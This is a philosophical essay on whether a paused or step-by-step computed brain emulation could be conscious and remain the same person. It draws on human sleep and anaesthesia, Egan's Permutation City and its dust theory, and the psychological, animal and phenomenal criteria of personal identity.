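Shaking the anaesthetised patient will not wake her while the drug is working, so appropriate stimulation has to include getting rid of the drug. Duncan's rule permits this because the drug is not one of the parts that make her conscious. The cooled patient needs much more help and would die without it. But Duncan accepts resuscitation, which restores the circulation just as the surgeons do. They give her back the conditions in which her brain works, without replacing the brain.

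The paused emulation belongs near the top of the table for ease of restarting, since pressing a key is no harder than shaking a sleeper awake. It ranks below the cooled patient because it is completely inactive. If its values are still in the machine's memory and the software is ready, everything needed for experience is present and correctly arranged, and the command only sets the emulation running.

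By Duncan's standard, starting an emulation from a saved state resembles the transplant more than the alarm clock, because the saved state needs more than a stimulus. It contains the values of the state variables, but not necessarily the rules by which they change, and it has no processor to carry out those rules. Someone has to add one, and if any parts of a computer are directly responsible for consciousness, the processor is surely among them. Loading the file also rearranges the computer's memory on a large scale.

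A saved state that has never been run, such as one prepared directly from a brain scan, needs the same additions. In principle, it could match a previously run file digit for digit. Duncan's definition depends only on how things are arranged at the time, so two identical files in the same surroundings cannot differ in capacity. Anyone who thinks that only the previously run file is a conscious being must therefore appeal to its history. History does determine whether there is a gap, since a gap needs experience on both sides. The file that has never been run has no earlier experience as an emulation, although the person whose brain was scanned did have earlier experience.

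### Does the capacity belong to the file or the machine?

With people, we never have to ask what has the capacity for consciousness. In the Noema article, Seth observes that brains have no sharp division between software and hardware. Evolution had no evident reason to make one person's mental software run on another person's brain, and keeping software and hardware separate takes energy. A cooled patient's memories are in the same place as the cells that will use them, so when she has the capacity for consciousness, there is only one thing it could belong to.

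An emulation's capacity for consciousness could belong to the file, the machine, or the two together. If the file alone had the capacity, a very long book containing the same numbers would seem to have it too. If the machine alone had it, every sufficiently powerful computer would already have the capacity to be Anna, or anyone else whose brain somebody might one day scan. More plausibly, the capacity belongs to the two together, once the machine holds the state in a form that it can continue from. The capacity would then end when someone removed the file and cleared the machine's memory, and there would be a capacity again when someone loaded the file into a suitable machine.

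This has some awkward results, because Shanahan's point that the hardware can do other work during a suspension applies to emulations too. Suppose the operators copy Anna's state from the machine's working memory to its disk, use the processor to calculate the month's wages, and then copy the state back. The machine's parts stay the same, but for a time they are not arranged so that a simple command to continue would produce experience. It is unclear whether copying the state back wakes Anna or reassembles her. Duncan admits that his boundary between stimulating a capacity and creating one is somewhat vague, but he believes there is always a fact about which has happened. Muehlhauser suspects that consciousness itself has a fuzzy boundary, as life does, in which case there may be no fact about when Anna's capacity disappears.

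### Does this let in too much?

A critic may say that almost anything is capable of consciousness if it gets enough help. Duncan considers a lifeless lump of tissue that someone could perhaps rearrange and improve until it had experiences. We would not want to say that the lump had the capacity all along. But if a paused emulation counts as a conscious being only because somebody could make it have experiences, the lump seems to count too.

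Duncan replies by limiting the help. His limits exclude the lump but include the heavy sleeper and the emulation that is loaded and ready to resume. However, they may be too strict about damage. If a small fault in a brain prevented any stimulus from producing experience until a doctor repaired it, Duncan's definition would imply that the patient had no capacity in the meantime. The philosopher Barry Dainton therefore considers a more generous category of "defective" capacities, which need only fairly minor alterations. This category would exclude the lump and presumably include a paused emulation whose machine had a broken power supply. But it leaves many borderline cases, because there is no obvious point at which repairs cease to be minor.

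Dainton and Tim Bayne also propose that something without the capacity may have a second-order capacity if it would acquire the ordinary one by itself under normal conditions. This test includes a brain that will repair its own fault and excludes a lump of tissue. But it makes too much depend on whether the repair comes from inside or outside. A paused emulation that needed a small repair before it could resume would fail the test while it waited for a technician, but might pass if the operators had installed a program to make the repair automatically. It is hard to believe that installing such a program could turn something that is not a conscious being into one.

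We could instead ask how much of the eventual mind already exists. Anna's file contains what is particular to her, so whoever loads it supplies a general-purpose computer and software, whereas someone turning the lump into a conscious being has to supply nearly all the organisation that will shape its experience. This explains why the file seems much closer to a person than the lump does. But this test would also count the very long book as capable of consciousness, and probably a sufficiently detailed scan that nobody had yet turned into an emulation. Duncan's limits seem better for deciding what is capable of consciousness, and they imply that a file on a shelf is not a conscious being. That is compatible with the parity argument, which requires only that Anna's emulation can be a conscious being on Monday despite having been stopped on Saturday.

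The argument gives no reason to think that Anna's emulation is a conscious being on Monday. It applies equally to a spreadsheet program. Since people have gaps in consciousness, closing the program every evening does not show that it lacks consciousness, though there are better reasons to think it is not conscious. Whether the emulation is conscious depends in large part on whether functionalism is true, and Butlin and colleagues adopt a version of functionalism only as a working hypothesis. Someone who thinks it 60 percent likely that an emulation would be a conscious being if it never stopped has reason to give about the same figure for one that sleeps at night and whose operators switch it off at weekends, but no reason to give a higher one.

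## Can an emulation that computes in separate steps have continuous experience?

We can learn little from human sleep and anaesthesia about an emulation that stops after every step of its calculation, because no human brain does that. But any emulation on a digital computer comes close to stopping this way. The software calculates the state of the brain at one moment and then at a slightly later moment, but no states in between. The computer may also run other programs before it takes the next step. Even an emulation that is never switched off could therefore be interrupted briefly thousands of times a second.

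### How an emulation runs

Scientists often describe nerve cells with differential equations, which give how fast quantities such as a cell's voltage are changing at each instant. A digital computer can only approximate this smooth change by a series of jumps. Linssen and Koene point out that the state of such a model is typically well defined only before and after each jump. Each jump covers an amount of simulated time called the *time step*, which modellers choose, often by rule of thumb. Shorter steps usually make the model more accurate, up to a point, but halving the step roughly doubles the computation.

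Suppose the time step is 0.1 milliseconds, so one second of the emulation's life takes 10,000 steps. To run in real time, the computer has to complete each step in 0.1 milliseconds. At a thousandth of that speed, each step takes a tenth of a second, and the emulation takes almost 17 minutes to live through one second. In general, if the time step is Δ*t* and the emulation runs *k* times slower than a brain, each step takes *k* × Δ*t* by an outside clock. In Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), emulations called Copies run 17 times slower than a brain, so each 0.1-millisecond step of a Copy's life would take 1.7 milliseconds to compute.

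The work within a single step is also spread out in time. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells and the hardware in Egan's novel has about a billion processors, so each processor would have to update about 86 cells, one after another. But in the model, all the cells change together. The software can keep all the old values until it has calculated all the new ones, so that no cell reacts too early to another's new value.

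Most computers also share their processors among several programs. The operating system saves one program's state, runs another program briefly, and then restores that state so that the first program can continue. This can interrupt an emulation between two steps or partway through a step.

A computer can emulate a brain in separate steps without going idle between them. If its processors work on the emulation without a break, the electrical activity in their circuits continues throughout. The software calculates a sequence of brain states with jumps between them, but the hardware gets from one state to the next by an ordinary physical process. The calculation stops only when the processors wait or do something else.

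### Why the emulation cannot detect a delay

An emulation computes its next state from only its present state and input. Suppose operators run an emulation twice from the same starting state and with the same inputs, but pause one run for a year after step 5,000. Both runs are in the same state at that point, so step 5,001 and every later step give the same results in both. If a researcher then asks the emulation in each run whether it noticed a pause, it will give the same answer. Its memories cannot contain any trace of the year, because no variable in the model changed during that time.

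The emulation could still learn about the delay from its inputs. If it were connected to a camera, it might see the trees outside change from green to bare in an instant. At the start of *Permutation City*, the Copy of a man called Paul Durham knows that his awakening was delayed only because the original Durham, who delayed it, left a note in the simulated room. The Copy also expects that if he visited the outside world through a robot, people's activity would look like a very fast blur. A delayed run may also take a different course if the software imitates noise with random numbers from a physical device, since it may receive different numbers, but those numbers carry no information about how long the operators waited.

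A functionalist can argue from this that delays between steps leave experience unchanged because, on this view, experience depends only on causal organisation, which a delay does not alter. So if the emulation hears a smooth second of birdsong in the unbroken run, it hears the same smooth second in the delayed run, even if the year's wait fell in the middle of a note. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell 2000), a study of Egan's novel, quotes a similar conclusion about Peer, a Copy who can afford only very slow computing and gives up all contact with the outside world: "One instruction per millennium—it makes no difference".

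Timing is arguably part of how a brain is organised, since a signal that reaches a nerve cell ten milliseconds late can have a different effect from one that arrives on time. But the model represents these intervals in simulated time, and slowing the whole computation keeps them in proportion. A person could not hear a melody played at one note a month, because the memory of each note would fade long before the next. An emulation running very slowly could still hear a melody played inside its own simulation, because its memories would fade more slowly by the same factor as the music. A functionalist could still insist that causes must follow one another at some minimum physical speed to produce experience, but it is hard to see what would set that speed when the emulation thinks and behaves in the same way at all speeds.

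The argument is about whether experience would seem continuous to the emulation. It does not show that the emulation has an experience at every moment by an outside clock, and during a year's wait it presumably has none.

### Simulating one step and wandering away

Some LessWrong users discussed a simulated brain whose states someone calculates with pencil and paper. One asked whether it would still be conscious if that person simulated one step and then left for a while. Another answered that consciousness is an activity, like running. If someone pauses a simulation of a running robot, the robot is frozen mid-stride and no longer running.

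This troubled the questioner. We say that we are conscious from morning until night, which treats consciousness as a physical process that starts and stops. But a program, or the sequence of states it goes through, has no particular period of activity, and only the machine or person carrying it out does. The questioner therefore suspected that consciousness depends on how a mind is related to outside time, and suggested a definition of consciousness that would exclude disembodied uploads. The reply was that we could just as well define "falling" to exclude skydivers. That seems right, because a new definition would not tell us whether the upload was having experiences.

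In the discussion, a simulated mind was also compared to a computer that calculates digits of pi for five seconds, does something else for one second, and then calculates more digits for another five. We can say that the computer spent ten or eleven seconds on pi, depending on how finely we divide the time. Perhaps the mind is likewise conscious during an interruption only if we describe it in long enough intervals.

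This works well for calculating pi but less well for experience. If somebody simulates a step in which a mind is in pain and waits a year before simulating the next, the pain lasts only a moment by the mind's own clock, so it would be wrong to say that the mind spent a year in pain. Yet we can't easily say that its experience stopped at the end of one step and resumed at the start of the next. A single nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, or ten steps, so one step is far too short to contain anything we would recognise as a thought or a sensation. If the emulation has experiences, they must depend on long series of steps. If an emulation took one step a year, a functionalist could say fairly exactly what it would experience, but there might be no precise answer to which years it was conscious in.

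### What if the steps are scattered or out of order?

If the length of the wait between steps doesn't affect experience, perhaps the location of each step doesn't either. One computer could calculate a step and send the result to a computer on another continent, which would calculate the next. A functionalist has no obvious reason to object. In Egan's novel, Durham runs much more extreme experiments on his Copy, who counts while the computer produces the Copy's mental states in a scrambled order. In one experiment, the computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then computes the states in between backwards. The Copy still experiences himself counting in the usual order.

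In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions about the novel, Egan concedes that this experiment would almost certainly be impossible. Nobody could work out the state of a detailed model of a brain and body ten seconds ahead without first computing thousands of intermediate states. Software can sometimes skip ahead in simpler systems. The Hashlife algorithm does so for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, but Egan doubts that it could work efficiently for a simulated human body. If it did, the emulation would remember ten seconds that no computer had worked through, and a functionalist would have good reason to doubt that anyone had experienced them.

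Egan describes a version that would be possible. The computer could work through the ten seconds in an obscure code, so that an observer would not recognise the intermediate states as those of a brain, and then produce the final state in the usual form. Afterwards it could produce the intermediate states in the usual form, in any order. But it would already have computed the ten seconds in their proper order. If the emulation had the experience of counting, it could have had it during the coded computation, whatever the computer displayed later.

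He also admits that Durham's experiments would prove nothing. The Copy's mental state at the end depends only on his state at the beginning, not on how the computer got there, so the Copy will remember counting normally whether or not the scrambling affected his experience at the time. Likewise, an emulation with ordinary pauses between steps would report smooth experience whether or not its experience was smooth, so its report would not settle the question.

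Durham nevertheless arrives at what the novel calls the *dust theory*. He reasons that if the states of a mind can occur in any order and at any distance from one another, perhaps nothing needs to compute them. Suitable states might already exist by chance among the countless events in the universe, like scattered grains of dust, and together they would make up somebody's experience. Durham comes to believe that a Copy's life would go on in the dust even after someone deleted the Copy.

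The usual reply is that each state of a conscious mind has to cause the next. When an emulation runs, its state after step 5,001 depends on its state after step 5,000, so a different earlier state would have led to a different later one. Two grains of dust that happen to match those states have no such connection. A long pause preserves the connection because the computer resumes from the saved state. Sending the state to another machine also preserves it, but displaying a recording of old states does not. In a film of a chess game, the position in one frame does not cause the position in the next, since both come from the earlier game, and cutting a frame would not change any later move.

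Egan answers that, according to the dust theory, causation is only correlation between states, so the dust is not missing any further connection. But even philosophers who think causation is only regular patterns usually mean patterns that hold across many cases. Searching the universe for one event to match each state in a person's life does not reveal such a pattern, because we choose the events to fit. Our list of which event comes next would have to contain all the information about the person's life that we claimed to find in the dust.

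Egan does not take the theory very seriously, although he has not heard a convincing, purely logical refutation of it. He objects that our universe is too orderly. If every suitable arrangement of dust produced an observer, he argues, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform physical laws by billions to one. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence that we seem to live in a world with such laws. Someone can accept that an emulation's experience survives a pause between steps without accepting the dust theory, as long as they also require each state to cause the next.

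### Theories on which the hardware matters

The argument so far rests on the assumption that only the pattern of causes in the emulated brain matters. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, rejects this assumption. He holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. A computer's consciousness would therefore depend on the arrangement of its circuits, which can be the same whether it runs a brain emulation or a payroll program. In conventional computers, each component directly affects only a few others, so supporters of the theory expect a computer running even a perfect emulation to have hardly any consciousness. They would expect more in a machine whose physical parts were connected much as nerve cells are.

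According to the theory, the timescale that matters is also the one at which the parts of a system have the greatest combined effect on one another. In a computer, this timescale would depend on the circuits, and the emulated brain's 0.1-millisecond step would have no special importance. The theory also holds that consciousness depends on what the parts of a system could do as well as what they are doing, so inactivity alone does not rule it out. A supporter who denied that an emulation was conscious would therefore be objecting to its hardware, and running the emulation without pauses would not answer that objection.

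Theories based on causal structure are difficult to test, a criticism that *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) mentions. Two systems with different internal wiring can respond identically to everything an experimenter does, yet such a theory may imply that only one of them is conscious. Supporters can compare the theory's predictions with what people report about waking and sleep, but accurate predictions about these states would not show that the theory is right about computers whose reports match ours.

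*Biological computationalism*, a proposal by Milinkovic and Aru, is more directly about time. They summarise it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). They accept that brains compute but think they do so differently from digital computers. Nerve impulses are separate events, but they arise from voltages and chemical concentrations that change continuously, and they alter those quantities in turn. Since the brain has no clean division between software and hardware, changes in the smallest parts of a cell can change the whole computation. The brain's limited energy supply also shapes how it works. Milinkovic and Aru conclude that brains compute "in physical time", whereas present AI systems largely simulate functions by a digital procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a review of ways to assess AI for consciousness, likewise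 contrasts this kind of processing with computation that is "discrete, clocked" and separable into levels.

They conclude that if consciousness depends on the brain's kind of computation, a conscious machine may need to compute in that way too, whatever it is made of. They do not claim that only living things can be conscious. An emulation on an ordinary computer might therefore not be conscious, because it only represents continuous voltages with lists of numbers that change in jumps. Making the jumps smaller would make the numbers more accurate but would not turn them into voltages. A machine built from analogue circuits might do better, although Linssen and Koene note that electrical noise and differences between components limit its accuracy.

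It is still an open question whether consciousness depends on this kind of computation. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, accepts much of its description of the brain but questions why limits on energy should matter for consciousness. It also points out that the theory, even if true, may not tell us whether a fully simulated brain would be conscious, though the commentary's author thinks one would be. An accurate emulation would model the brain's changing voltages and chemical concentrations, so the dispute is about whether simulating them is enough for consciousness.

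Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two reasons for thinking that it is not. One is that continuous processes allow a brain to handle information in ways that no digital computer can. Nerve cells can fire at any moment, and their voltages can take any value within a range, whereas a computer stores numbers with limited precision. Since brains are probably chaotic, rounding errors would eventually make an emulation diverge from the original brain. But weather is chaotic too, and computer models still reproduce the size, speed and formation of hurricanes, though they may fail to predict the exact weather on a distant date. Likewise, an emulation might think of a different word from the original person after a few minutes and still preserve everything that matters for consciousness.

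This version of the claim can in principle be tested. Klatzmann and Doerig suggest that someone who thinks chaos is essential could predict that people lose consciousness when their brain activity enters certain parts of its usual range and regain it when the activity leaves those parts. They find little evidence so far that any uniquely biological feature plays a crucial role.

The other reason is that continuous physical processes matter in themselves, even if a computer could process information in exactly the same way. Klatzmann and Doerig regard such claims as untestable. If a chip took over the work of a crucial part of a patient's brain, as in the argument about replacing brain cells, she would behave as before in every experiment, so no result could show that she had lost any experience. They concede that the claim could still be true. The functionalist's claim about pauses has a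 similar weakness, since the emulation would give the same answers whether or not the claim was true.

### Does human perception come in frames?

Some scientists have proposed that human perception is discrete. In the simplest version of this idea, we take in the world as a series of snapshots, perhaps several a second, and have no separate awareness of what happens between them. If so, experience can seem smooth to us even though it consists of separate pieces, and an emulation's computing in steps might seem less strange.

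We see smooth motion in a film although the projector shows only still pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* explains that the brain supplies the motion. A flash that lasts one millisecond can also remain visible for 100 to 400 milliseconds, and two spots shown in quick succession can appear simultaneous. These effects show that we can experience smooth motion without a smooth stimulus, but not that the experience itself comes in pieces, since a continuous process that blurred nearby moments together would have the same effects.

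A better argument that vision takes snapshots comes from an illusion. In films, the wheels of a wagon sometimes appear to turn backwards. The spokes look alike, so if each one moves almost to the next one's place between frames, the wheel seems to have turned back slightly. People occasionally see the same reversal when they watch a real wheel turn in steady light, as we would expect if vision took snapshots. But when people watch two similar moving patterns side by side, one can seem to reverse while the other does not. If vision took a single series of snapshots of the whole scene, both should reverse together. Some researchers explain the illusion by competition between groups of nerve cells that respond to opposite directions of motion. Others defend a subtler theory, in which the brain analyses a scene continuously but unconsciously and produces conscious perceptions only at intervals.

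Even if perception comes in frames, they would be much longer than an emulation's steps. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a frame lasting a tenth of a second would take 1,000 steps, and a flash that stayed visible for 100 to 400 milliseconds would last 1,000 to 4,000. An accurate emulation would therefore reproduce whatever frames the human brain has, and its experience would be as discrete as ours. The brain also keeps working between frames, whereas a computer can stop working on an emulation between steps. Discrete perception would show that experience can seem continuous without being so, but the case for ignoring delays between steps does not depend on perception being discrete.

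### Flickers of experience in language models

The philosopher Jonathan Birch takes seriously the possibility that if language models have any experience, it comes only in brief flickers. Computers in different places may handle different parts of the same conversation. Each burst of processing, which produces one small piece of text, might involve a moment of experience without any subject lasting through the whole conversation. An emulation's steps are much smaller than these bursts. A language model goes from its input to a new piece of text in one burst, whereas a step of 0.1 milliseconds covers about a tenth of a nerve impulse. More also passes from one step of an emulation to the next. In an ordinary language model, each burst needs essentially only the text so far, since the model can recompute any other stored results from it. An emulation passes on the entire state of the brain,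 including a mood, a half-finished thought and the fading trace of a sound. If its experience came in flickers, either the human brain's experience would too, or the flickers would depend on the hardware and no emulated thought could reveal them.

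## Does a person survive a gap in consciousness?

An emulation could be conscious on Friday and again on Monday without being the same person on both days. A similar doubt arises about humans, who very probably have gaps in consciousness too. Almost everyone believes that someone who falls into a dreamless sleep is still the same person on waking. Most philosophers agree, but they disagree about why, and some of their theories have trouble explaining it.

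### Descartes, Locke and Hume on sleep

René Descartes held that the mind never stops thinking, even in the deepest sleep. He used "thinking" to mean experience of every kind. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, summarises Descartes as holding that we are simple immaterial souls. Descartes took thinking to be the whole nature of such a soul, so a soul that stopped thinking would stop existing. He said we don't remember the night's thoughts because a deeply sleeping brain is unfit to store them. If he was right, there are no gaps in consciousness for a person to survive.

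John Locke rejected the view that the soul is always thinking in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, writing that "every drowsy nod" refutes it. Coleman (2019), in *Personhood, Consciousness, and God*, sides with Locke because the time just after we nod off seems blank when we look back on it. But it would also seem blank if we had experienced something and forgotten it, a difficulty that sleep researchers know well. Coleman argues more convincingly that philosophers who base a theory of the self on what we find in our own experience can't comfortably defend it by appealing to experiences that nobody remembers.

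Locke also asked what would follow if Descartes were right that the mind keeps thinking through the night. Suppose that Socrates's soul has its own thoughts, pleasures and pains while he sleeps, and that Socrates knows nothing of them when he is awake. Locke concluded that Socrates asleep and Socrates awake would then be two different persons, and that punishing the waking Socrates for what the sleeping one had thought would be as unjust as punishing a man for something his twin did.

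Locke reached this conclusion because he thought that a person extends as far back as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions, which most readers take to mean their memory. On this view, a person can survive a night without any experience. Locke accepted that we have no thoughts in sound sleep and that somebody might doubt whether the same soul is thinking the next morning, but he said that this doubt had nothing to do with whether it was the same person. If the woman who wakes is conscious of yesterday's actions as her own, she is the person who performed them.

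David Hume gave a third answer in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). When he looked inward, he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and he concluded that the self is a bundle of them. While sound sleep removes his perceptions, he wrote, he "may truly be said not to exist". The perceptions that return in the morning resemble and depend on the earlier ones, and Hume thought this is why we regard the whole series as one person. He didn't think anything else held the series together during sleep.

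### Three modern criteria

Philosophers today usually look for a criterion of personal identity, a condition that is necessary and sufficient for a person at one time to be the same individual as a person at another time. Under two of the main criteria, a person clearly survives sleep.

The psychological criterion comes from Locke, and its best-known modern defender is Derek Parfit. It requires psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character that causally link a person's earlier and later states. Most of these states persist without experience. A sleeping woman still knows her brother's name and still intends to phone him, because her brain stores both. The criterion therefore implies that she survives the night. It also makes her survival depend on what her brain stores, so if sleep erased all her memories, plans and character, the person who woke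 up would be someone else.

According to the animal criterion, which Eric Olson defends, we are human organisms, and a person survives as long as the organism's life continues. Life here means functions such as metabolism and the capacity to breathe and circulate blood. A sleeping organism does all of this, and a patient cooled for surgery presumably keeps enough of it to qualify. The mind plays no part in survival on this view, so a sleeper who never regains consciousness, but whose body goes on breathing for years, still survives. The usual objection is that if surgeons moved someone's brain into another body, the person would seem to go with the brain, though the organism would stay behind.

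In its simplest form, the phenomenal criterion says that a person survives for as long as their stream of consciousness continues, with each moment of experience joining directly onto the next. Philosophers call this joining phenomenal continuity. Dreamless sleep breaks the stream, so the simple form implies that nobody survives it. The bridge problem is how a person can survive such gaps if survival depends on phenomenal continuity.

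Ordinary sleep can't show which criterion is right, because it preserves the sleeper's memories, her living body and her brain's ability to produce experience. So the debate relies heavily on imaginary cases in which one of these continues without the others.

### Why survival might depend on the stream

The phenomenal criterion has enough in its favour to be worth rescuing from the bridge problem. Labukt (2023), in *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity*, asks you to imagine eating a piece of chocolate with your eyes closed. Your brain keeps producing the taste for another ten seconds, during which aliens painlessly give you new memories or a new body. It is hard to believe that you would stop existing while the taste continued. If the person at the end of the ten seconds will receive either more chocolate or hours of torture, you seem to have a selfish reason to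 hope for the chocolate.

The stream of consciousness can also seem necessary for survival. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne imagine that you permanently lose the capacity for experience while your body goes on behaving exactly as before. Many people would regard this as equivalent to death. Labukt shares this reaction and adds a more realistic case. Severe dementia destroys most of a person's memories and plans and can transform their character, so the psychological criterion seems to imply that nobody survives into severe dementia. You would then have no direct selfish reason to care how nurses treat the patient in your bed at the end. Since such patients seem to keep the capacity for experience, the phenomenal criterion implies that the patient could be you.

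A puzzle by the philosopher Bernard Williams shows how easily we can imagine future experiences as ours even without our memories. In one version, a machine exchanges the memories and characters of two people, after which one body receives a reward and the other is tortured. If you had to choose selfishly beforehand, you would probably want the reward to go to the body with your memories. In the other version, you learn only that you will be tortured tomorrow, and that before it starts you will lose your memories and acquire somebody else's. This prospect is frightening, although the same thing happens to one of the two people in the first version.

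Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, say that we can defuse the puzzle by distinguishing psychological from phenomenal continuity. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, describes their two imaginary devices: a brain-state transfer device, which moves someone's memories and character to another brain, and a stream diverter, which moves their stream of consciousness. If the devices swap your memories, character and stream with those of a man called Smith, Dainton and Bayne think that you end up in Smith's brain. If only the memories and characters are swapped, they think that you stay in your old brain, where your stream continues. On this view, it makes sense to fear tomorrow's torture if your stream will continue into it.

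These arguments all depend on intuitions about strange cases, and Duncan wanted one that did not. When you think that 2 + 2 = 4, he argues, you can be certain that the thought is occurring and that you are the one thinking it. Thinking takes at least a few milliseconds, so you can also be certain that you existed for as long as the thought lasted. The same goes for any brief, uninterrupted experience. If the same person exists from the start of one experience to its end, and then to the end of the next, the short periods can be added up for as long as the stream lasts. Duncan concludes that an unbroken stream of experience is enough for survival.

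Duncan then uses this result against the other two criteria. If aliens destroyed all of your body except your cerebrum while you were thinking that 2 + 2 = 4, and kept the cerebrum working normally, you would finish the thought without noticing. Duncan assumes that a cerebrum is not an animal, so you would have survived without remaining the same animal. If a neuroscientist erased your personal memories during the thought, you would have survived without them. In general, if a stream of consciousness can continue without something, that thing is not necessary for survival.

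Someone could still propose a mixed criterion, on which a person can survive in either of two ways. Duncan replies that such criteria lead to contradictions when different people meet the two conditions. Suppose that having the same brain is enough to make someone the same person, and so is having the same right arm. If surgeons attach Peter's right arm to Quinton, then Quinton is Peter because he has Peter's arm, and the man left with one arm is Peter because he has Peter's brain. Quinton would then be the one-armed man, which is false.

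The weakest step in Duncan's argument is the move from being certain of a thought to being certain of having lasted through it. If somebody destroyed you halfway through the thought and put a perfect duplicate in your place, the duplicate would feel just as certain of having begun it. Duncan denies that there is any difference between thinking such a thought and seeming to think it, just as there is none between being in pain and seeming to be. That is convincing for the part of the thought going on now, but less so for the part that has just ended, which the duplicate would also seem to have thought. Duncan's argument makes the claim about streams more attractive, but the claim probably still depends on intuition.

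### Getting from one stream to the next

Duncan denies that the stream of consciousness is necessary for survival because "I took a nap today and made it through." He adds that our ordinary thinking about responsibility, hope and regret depends on our surviving sleep. So he and most other defenders of the phenomenal approach look for something that persists through sleep and is related closely enough to the stream to account for a person's survival.

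Coleman divides the bridge problem into two parts. A theory has to connect the evening's stream of consciousness with the morning's, so that both belong to one person, and it has to explain where that person is in between. If a visitor asked who was sleeping in a bedroom, it would be very odd to answer that nobody was.

The philosopher John Foster argues that two streams of consciousness separated by sleep belong to the same person if the first could have continued into the second. One evening he fell asleep, and his alarm woke him the next morning. Had he stayed awake all night, a single stream would have run from the evening to the alarm, so he counts both streams as his. This connects the evening to the morning, but as Coleman points out, it does not explain what was in the bed while he slept.

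According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dainton's book *The Phenomenal Self* bases personal identity first on streams of consciousness and then on capacities for experience. His basic relation is co-consciousness, which holds between experiences that someone has together, such as two notes of a tune when the first is still fading as the second begins. Two capacities belong to the same person if they would have produced co-conscious experiences had they been active. A dreamless sleeper has no actual stream of consciousness, but she has a potential one, because at three o'clock her brain could have produced an experience that would have run into another a moment later, and so on until morning. On Dainton's view, the sleeper is the set of capacities that continues through the night.

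Duncan's version also relies on the capacity for consciousness, but he needs to say when a capacity at one moment is the same as a capacity at the next. He cannot say that they are the same if they belong to the same person, since he is trying to explain what makes someone the same person. He suggests comparing the physical parts that produce consciousness at each moment. On his view, the capacity has continued only if the parts common to both moments, arranged as they were, could still produce consciousness by themselves.

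If one neuron has changed, the rest of the brain could surely still support consciousness. If the entire cerebrum has been replaced, the rest could not, assuming that consciousness needs a cerebrum. The test applies only from one moment to the next, and Duncan links the moments in a chain. He has the same capacity for consciousness as he had at eight because, although much of his brain has changed since then, it never changed too much at once.

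The Notre Dame reviewer thinks Dainton's account of how a person survives a gap in consciousness is too weak. In one passage Dainton says that you survive if the range of experiences open to you stays the same. The reviewer replies that this range may grow or shrink during a gap, and that many people have roughly the same range anyway. The range alone is not enough to identify which of the people who wake in the morning is the one who fell asleep, or to distinguish you from a perfect copy. The obvious solution is to require that the evening's capacities for experience cause the morning's, but according to the reviewer, Dainton rules that out because he wants to keep phenomenal continuity separate from causal continuity.

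Dainton has a partial answer, because he also requires the capacities to be able to produce co-conscious experiences. The woman's capacities at midnight could have contributed to one stream with her capacities a moment later, but not with her twin's. This is presumably because the same brain is still there, which is close to Duncan's test. During a gap, then, the phenomenal approach seems to depend on a physical bond, although it starts from the idea that experience is what counts.

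Coleman objects that Dainton's solution gives up the main attraction of the approach, which is that we seem to be directly conscious of ourselves. A power to produce experience never becomes an experience, just as a vase's power to shatter does not itself shatter when the vase falls. So if I am a set of such powers, I never appear in my own consciousness.

Coleman proposes instead that the self consists of mental qualities, such as pains and colours as we sense them, which can exist without anyone being aware of them. He thinks that when a migraine wakes someone from dreamless sleep, the pain was already there and made her aware of it. On this view, the bundle of qualities that makes up a sleeper lasts all night. This solves both parts of the bridge problem, but it requires pains that nobody feels. The migraine example does not show that such pains exist, because an unconscious disturbance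 in the brain could wake a person and begin to hurt only as she woke. Coleman himself says that such cases are not a knockdown argument.

### Is an idle capacity as good as a stream?

Labukt argues that a capacity for consciousness does not seem as good a guarantee of survival as an actual stream of consciousness. It should seem as good if it is what allows people to survive sleep. In a case he calls The Conspiracy, aliens anaesthetise you and Barack Obama. They destroy your body and all of your brain except the cells that give you the capacity for consciousness, and use these cells to replace the corresponding ones in Obama's brain. The person who wakes up remembers being re-elected president.

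Dainton's and Duncan's theories imply that this person is you. Labukt does not expect everyone to agree about the case, but he thinks people would find it easier to believe that you survive if an unbroken stream of experience had connected your last thoughts before the operation to the memories of the election. Yet an ordinary anaesthetic can hardly determine whether you survive an operation, so you survive either both versions or neither.

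The philosopher Peter Unger noticed the same pattern in 1990 and concluded that we should trust our judgments about the cases without consciousness, because he thought actual experience distracts us from what matters to survival. A defender of the phenomenal approach can instead argue that if we are sure you survive when the stream continues, and the anaesthetic makes no difference, we should accept that you also survive The Conspiracy.

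A plausible explanation of why an idle capacity seems a weaker bond than a continuing stream is that we imagine the two cases differently. We imagine a continuing stream from the inside, following the experience to its end. An anaesthetised patient has no experience to follow, so we can only imagine the operation from the outside, as a few cells moving from one skull to another. If this explanation is right, it gives some support to Unger, since we can also imagine being Napoleon from the inside, and that does not show that any of us could become him. But the explanation does not show that our judgments about unconscious patients are correct, because from the outside we may overlook the one thing that counts.

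Labukt finds a second conflict when he asks how quickly somebody could replace the physical basis of consciousness. He describes three procedures:

- In *Phenomenal Replacement 1*, aliens anaesthetise you and replace the neurons that produce your consciousness with perfect copies, one at a time, within ten seconds.
- In *Phenomenal Replacement 2*, they anaesthetise you, remove and destroy all these neurons at once, and put in perfect copies ten seconds later.
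- In *Phenomenal Replacement 3*, they replace the neurons one at a time within ten seconds while you are awake and enjoying the taste of chocolate, which does not change at any point.

Phenomenal theorists agree that nobody survives Phenomenal Replacement 2. Dainton and Duncan put no limit on the speed of gradual replacement, so they have to say that you survive Phenomenal Replacement 1. Labukt can't see why Phenomenal Replacement 1 should be any better than Phenomenal Replacement 2. The only difference is that in the first, each new neuron is briefly connected to some old ones, and since nobody is conscious at the time, this preserves only the possibility of an experience. Yet he is strongly tempted to think that you survive Phenomenal Replacement 3, because the taste continues without interruption.

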